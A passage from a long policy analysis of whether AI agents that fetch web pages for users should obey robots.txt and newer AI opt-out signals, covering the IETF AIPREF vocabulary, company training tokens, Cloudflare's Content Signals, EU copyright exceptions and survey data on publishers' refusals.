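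Most people, however, can still read a site that refuses ChatGPT-User by opening it in a browser, as the resident can with the pool article. Perplexity exaggerates when it says that treating such assistants as suspect "would criminalize email clients and web browsers". The danger to disabled readers is real, but a narrower exception for assistive tools would address it without exempting every request that begins with a user's question.

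### Documents that users supply

Perplexity has also compared its fetches to copying and pasting. A spokesperson told Wired, in remarks that Techdirt quotes, that when a user gives the agent an address, it retrieves the page "the same way as if the user went to a page themselves" and pasted in the text. The model may receive the same words either way, but a resident who copies the article has visited the newspaper's site, while an agent's fetch brings the newspaper only a request from Perplexity's software.

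Google's NotebookLM, a research tool that answers questions about sources its users choose, shows how small the difference between a crawler and a browser can be. When a user supplies a web address instead of a file, the user still chooses the exact source, as with a pasted document, but Google's software fetches the page and generally ignores robots.txt.

If the resident pastes the pool article into a chatbot, the text arrives without any opt-out unless the resident copies that too. But a publisher can embed an opt-out in a PDF or an image, and a chatbot's software could check for it before giving the file to the model.

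But that refusal should not govern private use. Suppose a tenant uploads her lease and asks when she can end it. If the landlord had embedded an AI opt-out in the file, a chatbot that obeyed it would refuse to explain her own contract to her. The software also cannot tell whether she wrote the document, has permission to use it, or needs it read to her because she is blind. And the opt-out would be easy to evade, since a screenshot would not contain the embedded statement.

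The case for following an embedded opt-out is much stronger when the company wants the file for itself. If the chatbot's developer trains on users' conversations, the tenant's wish to understand her lease does not justify adding the landlord's text to a training set. The case is also much stronger if a user uploads a newspaper's archive to build a chatbot for the public.

The EU's 2001 copyright directive allows member states to let individuals copy works for private, non-commercial use if rightsholders receive fair compensation, which many countries collect through a levy on devices. This exception has no machine-readable opt-out. The Court of Justice held in 2014 that it covers only copies from lawful sources, and in 2022 that it can cover copies stored on a cloud provider's servers. In a country with the exception, the resident therefore has a reasonable argument for uploading the free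 pool article out of personal interest, but an estate agent who uploads it to advise a client does not, because that use is commercial.

A live fetch fits the private copying exception less easily. VCAST was an online service that recorded Italian television programmes its customers chose and saved them in cloud storage. In 2017 the Court held that the exception did not cover the service, because it also gave customers access to the programmes. OpenAI likewise supplies both the access and the copy when ChatGPT-User retrieves the article. The comparison is imperfect because VCAST retransmitted broadcasts, whereas the newspaper has already put the article on the open web.

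Britain introduced a private copying exception in 2014, but the High Court quashed it the following year. The United States has no such general exception and relies on fair use, though its courts have also considered who makes a copy. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Cablevision's customers, not the cable company, made the recordings on its remote video recorders, because the customers chose the programmes and pressed the button. That reasoning helps an AI company more when the user supplies the article than when the company's software decides which article to fetch.

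### Agents inside a subscriber's account

A subscriber who uses an agent to go through the week's local news has the newspaper's permission to read its articles, but she has also agreed to terms that may forbid automated access. The argument that the agent is a browser is in some ways strongest here, because she chose the newspaper and pays for it, and the agent may be working in a browser on her own computer.

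Robots.txt is badly suited to this case because it gives everyone the same instructions and cannot admit a subscriber's agent while refusing a stranger's. If the newspaper disallowed all crawlers and the subscriber's agent obeyed, the agent could not open articles she has paid to read.

Some agents also have no name that the newspaper could put in the file. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that requests from the agent in Perplexity's Comet look like those of a person using Chrome at home. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of seven AI browsing agents, found that a browser's technical details often fail to distinguish agents that share them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements were much more revealing. A detector that used them caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's caught one.

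If websites block every agent they recognise, developers have a reason to disguise theirs. Google-Agent identifies itself and uses a published list of network addresses, so a website can block it even though it generally ignores robots.txt. An agent that looks like an ordinary Chrome user is much harder to block.

The newspaper has a stronger case for restrictions when an agent does more than read, for example by posting comments. Such side effects were among the reasons for creating robots.txt in 1994. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* notes that users also trust these agents with decisions that affect their privacy. Developers have begun to give users more control. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* reports that people can choose which parts of their online identity Claude may use. That protects the subscriber but does little to address a newspaper's concerns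 about automated comments.

The newspaper's terms of service are a better place for these rules than robots.txt, particularly now that the Ninth Circuit has treated Amazon's customers, not Perplexity, as the ones who accessed Amazon's computers. A ban on all automation would be too broad, since it could cover password managers and screen readers. The newspaper could instead require agents to identify themselves, limit how many articles they open in an hour, and forbid them from posting comments. Those terms would protect it from copying and spam without stopping the subscriber from using an agent to help her read.

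### What would change the answer

Cloudflare has suggested that the "bots vs. humans" distinction will matter less as the two become harder to tell apart, and that websites should instead consider questions such as whether a crawler's load is proportionate to the traffic it sends back. Such questions may help a site decide which visitors to block, but they do not settle when a developer's agent should check robots.txt.

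The number of pages and who chose them are a better guide. If the resident gives ChatGPT the pool article's address and asks for a translation, the request is very close to ordinary browsing. If the resident asks only whether the pool is closing, the request is less like browsing because ChatGPT chooses the source, though it may still need just one page. An agent that follows links through the newspaper's archive should obey the rules for crawlers, even if it does so to answer a single question.

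Even a single fetch can count as crawling if the agent's operator stores the page. If OpenAI keeps the pool article and uses it to answer other residents, its copy serves the same purpose as one that OAI-SearchBot collected, and there is little reason to apply robots.txt to only one of them. Cloudflare's newer controls distinguish between using a page and storing it. PPC Land describes three levels of permission, the strictest of which lets an agent interact with a page but not store or reuse anything from it.

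The user's presence matters less than it first appears. Suppose the resident tells an agent to check the pool's page every morning. The agent visits on a schedule while the resident is asleep, as a crawler might, but it requests one page a day, and feed readers have checked for news this way for decades. Presence matters more inside an account, where a subscriber who is watching can stop an agent before it cancels the wrong subscription.

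## How technical standards describe uses other than training

The newspaper can name ChatGPT-User in its robots.txt file, but the format doesn't let it tell OpenAI that it welcomes links to the pool article but not answers written from it. Since early 2025, an IETF working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) has been trying to develop a vocabulary that websites can use to express such choices. The group is fairly close to agreeing on what "training" means. For inference, it wrote a category, replaced it, deleted the replacement and then, in September 2026, restored a narrower version of the original.

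### A vocabulary and a way to attach it

The IETF group's work has included inference from the start. Its charter, restated in the July 2025 minutes in IETF's *AI Preferences*, covers AI "model development, deployment, and use". Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, traces the project partly to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to follow robots.txt and similar protocols.

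AIPREF has split the task between two drafts. The vocabulary draft defines categories of use. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, let a site allow or disallow each category, and any category the site does not mention has the value "unknown". The attachment draft connects those choices to content. In it the IETF group offers two places for a statement: a line in robots.txt, or an HTTP header, which is a piece of information that a server sends along with a page. A header might read:

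```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

The header disallows training, allows search and leaves preferences about all other uses unknown. It comes with the article, so a fetcher or browsing agent that never opens robots.txt still receives it.

Keller and Thomson let the recipient decide whether to follow a preference, and they allow that some purposes might justify ignoring one. A finished standard would therefore define what a refusal means, but it would not determine whether anyone has to comply.

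The standards also do not specify what a developer should do with an "unknown", so the legal effect of a publisher not stating a preference still varies by country.

### From "AI use" to "AI output"

In July 2025, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) had a broad category called "AI use" for what AI systems do with content apart from training. Open Future (2026), where Keller works, recounts that a design team had earlier met in London, found two positions on the category irreconcilable, and run short of time to discuss it. The editors kept the category but changed its name, which was originally "ai-inference".

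Critics thought the "no AI use" option too broad. Breadth alone is a weak objection, since a site owner may want to refuse everything AI does with a page. The stronger objection is that the option also covers browser translation and software that describes photographs to blind readers, because both run on trained models. Few publishers who tick it have those uses in mind, but a developer who obeyed it literally would have to switch them off.

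Search companies had a different complaint, that the draft's "search" category was of little use to them. The draft placed search inside AI use, which excluded training, but search engines train models on the pages they index.

The working group held a last call, the final review before it sends a draft on for approval, but could not agree on the text. By November 2025 it was "back to square one", according to IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), which the group generates with AI to supplement its official minutes.

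Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes how the group drafting the vocabulary moved from categories based on inputs to categories based on outputs at its October 2025 meeting. An input-based rule concerns whether an article goes into a model, while an output-based rule concerns whether the article appears, in some form, in what the user sees. The group left the meeting with "AI Output" in place of AI use, a narrower "Search", and "Foundation Model Production" for training.

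*A Vocabulary for Controlling Usage of Content* (Madhavan, Canel and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Microsoft, would let sites state preferences about how AI systems display their content. It extends controls that search engines already obey. For instance, a site can tell a search engine not to show an excerpt of a page, and the engine may still read and rank the page. Under the proposal, a site could let its content appear in an AI system's outputs, keep it out, or allow only word-for-word excerpts with a link. The training of generative models is a separate choice, and the proposal does not otherwise restrict a system's internal processing.

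This helps publishers, who can see an answer but not what happens inside a data centre. It also means search engines do not have to rank a page they are not allowed to process.

The difficulty is deciding when an output has used an article. Suppose a chatbot reads ten local stories about the council's budget, four of which give the pool's closing date, then writes two sentences that include the date and cites one of the four. It is unclear whether it has also used the other three, or the six that never mentioned the date but led the model to treat the closure as more than a rumour. A developer could be sure of complying only by keeping refused articles away from the model altogether, which is what the input-based rule requires.

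By March 2026 the group had dropped AI output. According to the minutes of that month's meeting (IETF, 2026), Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, said that many of the contentious terms had gone and that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them. The chairs now wanted the least text that people could agree on and build with, which the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), also AI-generated, calls a "Minimum Viable Product".

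IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that participants argued over whether to define categories by purpose, such as "search", or by technology, such as "input to a generative model". Purposes are easier for site owners to understand, but engineers can more easily tell whether a technology is in use. In the draft of 19 August 2026, Keller and Thomson (2026) defined only two categories, search by purpose and AI model training by technology, and excluded summaries from search. The draft therefore gave a newspaper no term for refusing AI summaries.

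The group met in person in late August, and on 14 September the editors published a version that restored "AI Use", less than four weeks after it had been removed.

### The September 2026 definitions

| Label | Use it covers | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `train-ai` | Using content "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" | Training models that do only non-generative tasks |
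| `ai-use` | Using content "as input to a generative AI model" | Content "directly provided by the user" |
| `search` | Using content in an application that mainly exists to "select assets and direct users to the location of those assets" | Summaries |

The editors warn that no part of the draft reflects consensus. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, reports progress towards a definition of training. She also reports mostly provisional agreement on search, after a longer and more heated argument. She describes the discussions about AI use as contentious and ongoing.

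Search was harder to describe than training because ranking itself uses models. To decide how high to rank the pool article, a search engine runs it through models it has trained partly on other people's pages. If the newspaper wrote `train-ai=n, search=y` and an engine took both settings literally, the first might forbid some of the training that search requires.

Keller and Thomson define search by what the reader gets. Each result must link to the page's original location, and any excerpt must help the reader judge whether the result is relevant. A site that allows search also allows any processing within an application that meets these conditions, including training, as long as the resulting models and their outputs are used only in that application. Where search overlaps with another category, the search preference takes precedence.

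I think this definition of search is about as good as we're likely to get, but it still requires a lot of trust from publishers. They can check the links and excerpts, but not whether a model trained for ranking was later used in a chatbot.

The definition of "search" also depends on an application's "primary purpose". A page of ten links clearly meets the definition. ChatGPT shows links too, but most people open it to get an answer, so an article that OpenAI's search crawler collects may never be used for "search" in this sense, even though the crawler is named OAI-SearchBot.

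Keller and Thomson's definition of a generative model excludes models used for classification, ranking or scoring, even if they write out their reasons. So on a natural reading, the newspaper that sets `ai-use=n` is asking OpenAI not to give its passages to the model that writes the answer, but is not asking OpenAI to keep the article out of the index. European copyright law may treat the index differently, since storing a copy there is the step that most resembles text and data mining.

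### What a user "directly" provides

The exclusion for content that a user directly provides removes the worst consequence of the July 2025 category. If a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot, for example, the landlord's `ai-use=n` does not apply. But the draft does not yet define "directly", and the editors have left open whether giving a web address counts as providing the page.

Both answers have awkward results. If an address counts, a resident who types in the pool article's address and asks for a translation gets one despite the newspaper's refusal, but a company that feeds ten thousand addresses to a model might also get around refusals by claiming to be the user. If it doesn't count, the resident can get the translation only by opening the page and pasting in the same text.

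The group's mailing list shows some of the disagreement (IETF, 2026). On 31 August, Nate Hake posted three scenarios to test the phrase, and five other people replied within three days. In October he started another thread, asking why the group was protecting "non-consensual AI 'user' usage". Farzaneh Badiei started one on accessibility in November. The September draft was still the latest on 6 November, when Nottingham circulated an agenda for that month's IETF meeting in San Francisco and asked members about meeting again in February 2027.

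### When two statements conflict

More than one statement can apply to an article. Suppose the newspaper allows its articles to appear in AI answers and puts `train-ai=n, ai-use=y, search=y` in its robots.txt file. But a freelance reporter wrote the pool article, and her contract keeps her work out of AI answers, so the newspaper's server sends that page with a header containing only `ai-use=n`. Under Keller and Thomson's default rule, one refusal is enough to disallow a use.

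| Category | robots.txt | Header | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Disallow | No statement | Disallowed |
| AI use | Allow | Disallow | Disallowed |
| Search | Allow | No statement | Allowed |

The rule suits the reporter, but it also lets anyone who can attach a statement block the use, because the recipient often cannot tell who made the statement. If the newspaper's hosting company added `ai-use=n` to every page by default, it would override the newspaper's deliberate choice to allow AI use. A contract can still take precedence, so a newspaper that licensed its archive to OpenAI would not undo the deal by leaving an old refusal in place.

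Within a single statement, however, a permission can override a refusal. If the newspaper wrote `ai-use=n, ai-use=y`, only the last value would count, and the use would be permitted. Typing errors also tend to erase a refusal. Quotation marks around the `n` make that preference unknown, and a capital letter in a label makes the whole statement unreadable, leaving every category unknown.

### The five cases in the new vocabulary

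The newspaper's robots.txt file currently has no Content-Usage line, so its preferences are unknown under this vocabulary in all five cases. Its rules for GPTBot and ClaudeBot still apply to those crawlers. The table shows what changes if the newspaper refuses training but allows search, and then if it also refuses AI use.

| Case | `train-ai=n, search=y` | With `ai-use=n` added |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawl | Disallowed | Disallowed |
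| Answer index | Unknown for written answers | Disallowed for written answers |
| Live fetch | Unknown | Disallowed if ChatGPT chose the page, unsettled if the resident gave its address |
| Supplied document | No category applies | No category applies |
| Logged-in browsing | Unknown | Disallowed if the agent chose the article, unsettled if the subscriber did |

Without the AI use category, the vocabulary doesn't cover most of what an AI agent does with the article. Whether a developer should infer a refusal of retrieval from a refusal of training is a separate question. Even the full vocabulary describes only uses of content, so no category covers the subscriber's agent posting a comment under the pool article.

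### The shared training token

The training token that four large companies backed on 30 October 2026 comes from a draft by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. Rijo reproduces the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A company that honours the token looks for this group and applies the ordinary robots.txt rules to it. Here the site refuses training on everything except its press kit, where it states a preference in favour of training. The group doesn't restrict crawling, so OpenAI could collect the pool article for search but would have to leave it out of training.

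Kelley's method has an advantage over a Content-Usage line because existing software can already read Kelley's token, whereas Google's software, as Sasson notes, discards robots.txt lines it does not recognise. The method would also spare the newspaper from tracking new training crawlers, at least those of participating companies.

| Company | Start date | Scope of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training, with a separate choice for grounding |
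| Google | Early 2027 | Training, and grounding in Gemini |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training |
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date given | Training |

The same three lines will therefore restrict more uses at Google than elsewhere. Google will treat the token as a block on Google-Extended, its existing control, which covers both training and some grounding. A newspaper cannot use this token to tell Google to keep its articles out of training but in Gemini's answers. Google's *Changelog* (2026) calls the token only a "training preference signal", so a site owner could easily miss the difference.

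Microsoft separates AI training from search grounding. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, quotes the company's promise that sites can make choices about "training, grounding, or both" and stay eligible for Bing's search results. Sites that used the older NoArchive and NoCache tags to opt out must switch to the new controls by 1 March 2027, four weeks after those controls start.

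In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI limits its promise to "foundational generative AI training" and keeps its existing crawler controls. The announcement therefore gives the newspaper no new way to refuse ChatGPT-User.

The token has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and Cooper counts more than 1,000 a year. She expects the lack of standing to matter little if the largest companies obey the token and site owners adopt it. She mainly criticizes the companies for offering no matching signal for search, even though two of them account for almost the entire web search market. Under the working group's definition, a "search only" signal would have let a newspaper stay in Google's search results without supplying content for Google's AI summaries. A search company would give up more by honoring that signal than by honoring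 one about training.

### Signals that already cover inference

Website owners who do not want to wait for the IETF have other signals to choose from, some of which name inference directly.

| Signal | Where the site puts it | Effect on AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Content Signals | A line in robots.txt | `ai-input=no` refuses use in answers |
| Really Simple Licensing | A licence file that robots.txt points to | Can refuse use in answers or set a price |
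| TDMRep | An HTTP header, the page's code or a site-wide file | Refuses it only if it counts as text and data mining |
| Google-Extended | A group in robots.txt | Refuses it in Gemini, but not in Google Search |

Cloudflare's Content Signals has three signals, `search`, `ai-input` and `ai-train`. A site can set each to yes or no, or omit it to state no preference. The `ai-input` signal covers putting content into AI models, including for retrieval and grounding. This is close to the IETF group's definition of AI use, but without the exclusion for what a user provides. Supporters submitted the idea to the working group as an individual draft, IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), which was due to expire in April 2026.

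Really Simple Licensing, which a group of web publishers and platforms launched in September 2025, adds payment terms. The newspaper would add a License line to robots.txt, linking to a machine-readable file of terms. It could set different terms for search, training and AI input, and ask for a fee per crawl or for each answer that draws on the article. This suits a publisher who objects more to unpaid use than to AI answers. But a company that ignores the terms owes nothing unless copyright or contract law requires payment.

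TDMRep does not divide uses by purpose. A site sets `tdm-reservation` to 1 to reserve its text-and-data-mining rights, and can add the address of a policy with licensing terms. Whether the reservation covers retrieval at inference depends on whether retrieval legally counts as mining. A Court of Justice ruling on that question would settle whether existing TDMRep reservations cover retrieval, without publishers having to change them. Because the reservation applies to all mining, a court that treats large-scale indexing as mining might also read it as a refusal of ordinary search engines.

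Google-Extended is a name in robots.txt that covers only some of Google's AI uses. It has no crawler of its own, and Google applies it to pages that its other crawlers have collected. According to PPC Land, it controls the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. It does not affect Google Search, including the AI Overviews above the results. If the newspaper blocks Google-Extended, the pool article should disappear from answers in the Gemini app, but Google can still use it in an AI Overview when a resident types the same question into Google.

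Google explains in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that its older display controls for featured snippets also apply to AI Overviews. A site that uses them to keep its text out of an overview can lose its ordinary search excerpt too. Google has since begun offering a separate control in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners.

A newspaper could publish several of these signals at once, and the rules for combining them differ. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry's technical standards body, treats the last value of a repeated Content Signal as the one that applies, whereas under the IETF draft the most restrictive statement applies. If one Content-Signal line refused AI input and a later line allowed it, a developer using IPTC's method would put the pool article in an answer, but a developer who treated the two lines as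 separate statements under the IETF rule would leave it out.

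## Whether refusing training also means refusing retrieval

The newspaper's robots.txt file disallows OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers but has no rule about AI answers. A developer who wants to respect the newspaper's wishes therefore has to guess whether the refusal also covers live fetches. The argument that it does has three premises.

1. The newspaper refused AI training.
2. It refused because AI companies would use its articles without paying.
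3. An AI answer built from an article is also an unpaid use.
4. So the refusal should cover AI answers too.

This is convincing for some publishers, but it assumes that the newspaper made the decision itself, that payment was its reason, and that anyone with a reason to object to a use has decided to refuse it. The last assumption fails even for an editor who wrote every line of the file. She may resent both uses and still refuse only training, because she might lose readers if the newspaper disappeared from ChatGPT's answers.

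### Which reasons carry over

*Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, published by the marketing software company BuzzStream, quotes Harry Clarkson-Bennett, the Telegraph's director of search engine optimisation. He said publishers block AI bots because "there's almost no value exchange", since the companies won't pay for articles and their products aren't designed to send readers back. Much the same complaint applies to AI answers, and the Telegraph's robots.txt file blocks retrieval bots as well as training bots.

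The complaint is weaker if a service benefits the site in some other way. Cloudflare (2025) describes an older arrangement in which sites let software collect their pages and got visits, or at least credit, in return. An AI answer with a prominent link can still provide some of that, but a training crawl almost never does.

Server load is a weaker reason to refuse retrieval than to refuse training. Answering a resident's question about the pool usually takes one request to the newspaper's site, while a training crawl may take its whole archive. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) reports that training accounted for 48 per cent of AI crawling on the network in the third quarter of 2026, against 12 per cent for search and user requests together. The share for search and user requests was only 3 per cent a year earlier, so sites with small servers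 may come to object to retrieval too, but a limit on requests per minute would suit them better than a refusal.

A publisher that fears being misquoted may have reason either to allow retrieval or to refuse it. A model with the article in its input should make fewer mistakes about it than one relying on its training, and a link lets the reader check. But an answer that names its source attaches the source's name to any mistake, such as the details that Gemini added to Like Company's dolphin story.

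People who object to AI as such, like an illustrator who thinks generative AI is ruining her trade, will object to retrieval as much as to training. But few large news sites block every AI bot. BuzzStream found that 14 per cent of the leading American and British ones blocked all 11 of the bots it checked.

Publishers might also refuse training because they can't undo it, a concern that hardly applies to retrieval. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue that agreeing to training means agreeing to all future uses of the model, because opting out has no effect once a model has learned from a work. Retrieval needs the article again for each new fetch, so a publisher who regrets allowing it can still withdraw permission. Hutiri and colleagues treat training, inference and the distribution of outputs as separate points of consent.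 A cautious publisher could sensibly refuse training and try allowing retrieval.

### What sites ask for when they can choose

OpenAI and Anthropic let site owners allow or refuse bots separately for each purpose, such as training or retrieval, so robots.txt files contain some evidence of what owners want. Cloudflare's public data service, Radar, counts the files that name each bot in a Disallow or Allow rule. TechnologyChecker retrieved the counts for 28 September 2026, when Cloudflare parsed 4,242 files.

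| Bot | Purpose | Files with a Disallow rule | Files with an Allow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 520 | 326 |
| OAI-SearchBot | Search index | 268 | 295 |
| ChatGPT-User | User requests | 315 | 288 |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 446 | 283 |
| Claude-SearchBot | Search index | 177 | 153 |
| Claude-User | User requests | 178 | 149 |

At least 205 of the 520 files that disallow GPTBot do not disallow ChatGPT-User by name. If owners who refused training generally wanted to refuse retrieval too, and knew how, each company's training and retrieval agents would have about equal Disallow counts. Some owners who left out ChatGPT-User may never have heard of it, but among owners who name it, refusals only slightly outnumber permissions, whereas refusals of GPTBot outnumber permissions by 1.6 to 1.

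The counts don't show which files overlap. Some owners who allow ChatGPT-User must also be allowing GPTBot, so owners who refuse training probably refuse retrieval more often than the nearly even split suggests. The sample is also unusual. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) draws it from the top 10,000 domains and counts a rule covering only certain paths as a partial refusal or permission, so one file can appear in both columns.

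The September counts may be unreliable too. The number of files disallowing GPTBot fell from 682 to 497 in one week that month, which TechnologyChecker attributes to a change in the sample. But the gap was even wider in the July snapshot, before the drop, when 633 files disallowed GPTBot and 280 disallowed ChatGPT-User.

Large news sites are closer to the publisher described in the argument. In BuzzStream's sample, 62 per cent blocked GPTBot, 49 per cent OAI-SearchBot and 40 per cent ChatGPT-User. BuzzStream's finding that 71 per cent blocked at least one retrieval bot is weaker evidence of a general refusal than it seems, because it depends heavily on Claude-Web, a name that 66 per cent of the sites blocked but that is not among the three bots Anthropic now lists. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that 24 of the 50 biggest news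 sites permitted ChatGPT-User.

Young software companies are very different, because they want people to find their websites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups from one investor's directory. Eighteen blocked a training crawler, but 15 of those blocked none of the three AI search crawlers in the study. Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, so they have an interest in the subject, but they fixed their counting rules before collecting the data. A developer who took those 15 companies' refusal of training as a refusal of AI search would probably be acting against their wishes.

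### Refusals that the site owner did not write

On many sites, a platform or hosting company set the opt-out from AI training by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) traced the opt-outs on 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany to whoever had set them. Default settings at platforms and hosting companies produced 15 to 78 per cent of the opt-outs, depending on the country.

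The Czech Republic had the highest share, almost entirely because of Shoptet, an e-commerce platform. Shoptet's default allows search, refuses training and leaves the setting for AI answers blank. A shopkeeper who never opened the settings had no reason for refusing training that could also apply to retrieval. Shoptet's own choice is evidence against the view that refusing training also refuses retrieval, since the platform could have refused AI answers too.

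In 2025, Cloudflare refused training on behalf of the 3.8 million domains that used its managed robots.txt file, but it left the signal for AI input blank because, in its words, "we don't want to guess". The template in Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* (2026) still leaves that signal blank. It disallows eight crawlers by name, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot, but none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's search or user bots.

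But the template now also contains `use=reference`, a signal Cloudflare is testing that permits indexing, excerpts and links. Summaries require the next level up, `use=full`. A developer could reasonably read the new line as an objection to AI summaries, even though Cloudflare still hasn't asked these customers about AI input.

Other owners copy a list of bots from somewhere and never update it. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* reports that the number of sites naming GPTBot in their robots.txt files rose from zero to almost 125,000 in August 2023, the month OpenAI documented the bot, and reached 578,000 by November. ClaudeBot appeared in only 2,382 files that December. An owner who copied a list that autumn did not make a deliberate choice to allow Claude-User.

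*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found a similar gap. Among sites with rules for particular crawlers, 19.9 per cent named OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and 4.9 per cent named its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. At least three quarters of the sites that named GPTBot therefore did not name OAI-SearchBot. When a site refuses training but doesn't mention search, its rules are poor evidence of whether the owner would permit or refuse search.

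### The case for treating retrieval more strictly

A publisher who does weigh training and retrieval separately may well mind retrieval more. A model trained on the pool article may never answer a question about the pool, and without retrieval it can't report anything the council announced after training ended. An agent fetches the article live when a resident wants the news in it, and the answer may leave her with no reason to open the article, in which case the newspaper loses that visit.

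Some of the evidence for this substitution comes from the Pew Research Center study of 68,879 searches by 900 American adults in March 2025, in which people rarely clicked the links inside Google's AI summaries. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a protocol that would let sites charge AI agents, notes two limits of the study. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused people to click less, and it determined which searches had produced a summary by running them again later. Some of the people in the study only wanted a date, which an ordinary search excerpt might have given them.

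Defenders of retrieval can reply that an answer based on retrieval can name the newspaper and link to the article, while a model that answers from its training usually does neither. This can be very valuable to some sites, since a shop may make a sale because a chatbot quoted its price, and a mention may help a start-up become known. Large publishers that blocked AI bots also lost traffic compared with those that did not, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025).

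But a link only helps a newspaper if people follow it. Cloudflare compares the number of pages a company's bots crawl with the number of visits its products send back. TechnologyChecker reports that Anthropic's bots crawled 36,551 pages per visit in the third quarter of 2025 and 988 a year later, as more of its crawling came from users' questions. That supports the reply. But Perplexity, which BuzzStream says has no training crawler, still crawled 1,083 pages per visit, compared with about 5 for Google. The true ratios may be lower, because the measure doesn't count visits from apps that don't identify themselves as the source, but a company that only retrieves can evidently send very few readers.

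The substitution argument gives publishers a good reason to refuse retrieval, and perhaps gives lawmakers a reason to require permission for it. It helps much less in interpreting a refusal of training. A publisher worried mainly about lost visits would have blocked OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User first. If its file names only GPTBot, it probably had a different worry or did not know about the other two.

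### When a site has not mentioned retrieval

The rule for sites that state no preference matters more than the rule for sites that refuse, because so few sites refuse anything. Lawenda found an AI training opt-out on 0.7 to 3.8 per cent of the listed sites, depending on the country. A fetcher that finds "unknown" under the IETF draft, or a blank Cloudflare signal, still has no instruction on whether to request the page.

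Treating the absence of an opt-out as permission suits sites that want readers and have never thought about AI, and other sites need only add a line to a file. Hutiri and colleagues object that this opts everyone in by default. Copies of a work can appear all over the web, and new AI systems keep arriving, so an individual artist cannot refuse them all. The objection is weaker for a newspaper that controls its own site.

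Hutiri and colleagues would make refusal the default. When a user made a request, software would check it against conditions the rightsholders had set and use a work only if the request met them. The researchers work at Sony AI, part of a group with a large music business, and their case study is music, an industry with long experience of licensing. Their approach seems harder to apply to ordinary web pages. Of the 569 start-ups that Mehri and colleagues studied, 467 named no AI crawler. An agent that treated silence as refusal would have to avoid all 467, though most would presumably be pleased to appear in its answers.

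The law can set a default so that developers and publishers don't have to guess what silence means. EU law already treats silence as permission for text and data mining, and as refusal for copying that no exception covers. A legislature could also require platforms to ask their customers, so that fewer sites are silent. Lawenda found that opt-outs covered 60 to 95 per cent of a platform's sites when set by default, but at most 2.1 per cent when owners had to switch them on. A question at sign-up, like the one Cloudflare asks about new domains, at least records a decision. It would also avoid a legal problem with defaults, since courts have not settled whether a platform's setting counts as the rightsholder's own choice.

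Until then, developers can make better inferences about retrieval than assuming that a refusal of training covers it. If a site disallows ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User but doesn't mention Claude-User, its owner has refused live fetches by two companies and has probably overlooked a third, so Anthropic should stay away too. Such gaps are common. Of the sites in Lawenda's lists that refuse AI crawlers by name, 20 to 42 per cent, depending on the country, name only one company's crawlers. A comment such as "no AI use of any kind" would also be good evidence of a wider refusal. If an owner has named all three of OpenAI's bots and refused only GPTBot, developers don't need to infer anything, because the owner has allowed the other two.

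### Uses that even a clear refusal should not stop

Some uses should go ahead whatever the site owner prefers. Participants in the IETF's work have discussed accessibility, research, archiving and the public interest as possible grounds for ignoring a preference. Copyright law already has exceptions of this kind. Hutiri and colleagues mention a US exception that lets congregations use literary and musical works in religious services. The EU's exception for scientific research has no opt-out.

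Accessibility has the strongest case for overriding an opt-out. Under a 2017 EU directive, a blind person with lawful access to a work may make an accessible copy, or have someone make one for her, without the rightsholder's permission. An agent that reads the whole pool article aloud to a blind resident does something very similar. A two-sentence summary fits less well, because the directive requires the accessible copy to respect the integrity of the work. The override should therefore depend on what the agent does with the page, such as reading it aloud or describing its pictures. This would also spare users from proving a disability to a chatbot.

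Refusals that owners may have meant for AI developers also hinder researchers and archivists. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive both scholars and AI developers use, respects robots.txt, and many owners block its crawler to keep their pages out of training. Lawenda compared a list of Slovak sites drawn from Common Crawl with a random sample from the national registry and found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs, so opt-outs make even research about them less accurate. Letting a university's archive override opt-outs would fix some of this without helping a commercial chatbot, provided the archive did not pass its copies on for training.

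A public-interest override is harder to limit. Lawenda cites a 2026 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues in which 60 per cent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 per cent of misinformation sites. If agents interpret every such refusal broadly, their answers may rely more on misinformation sites. This serious risk may justify letting an agent check a council's emergency notice or a politician's published statement despite a refusal. But nearly all journalism is in the public interest, so a company allowed to ignore refusals on that ground alone could ignore almost every newspaper's refusal.

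## How widely opt-outs are published and which AI agents follow them

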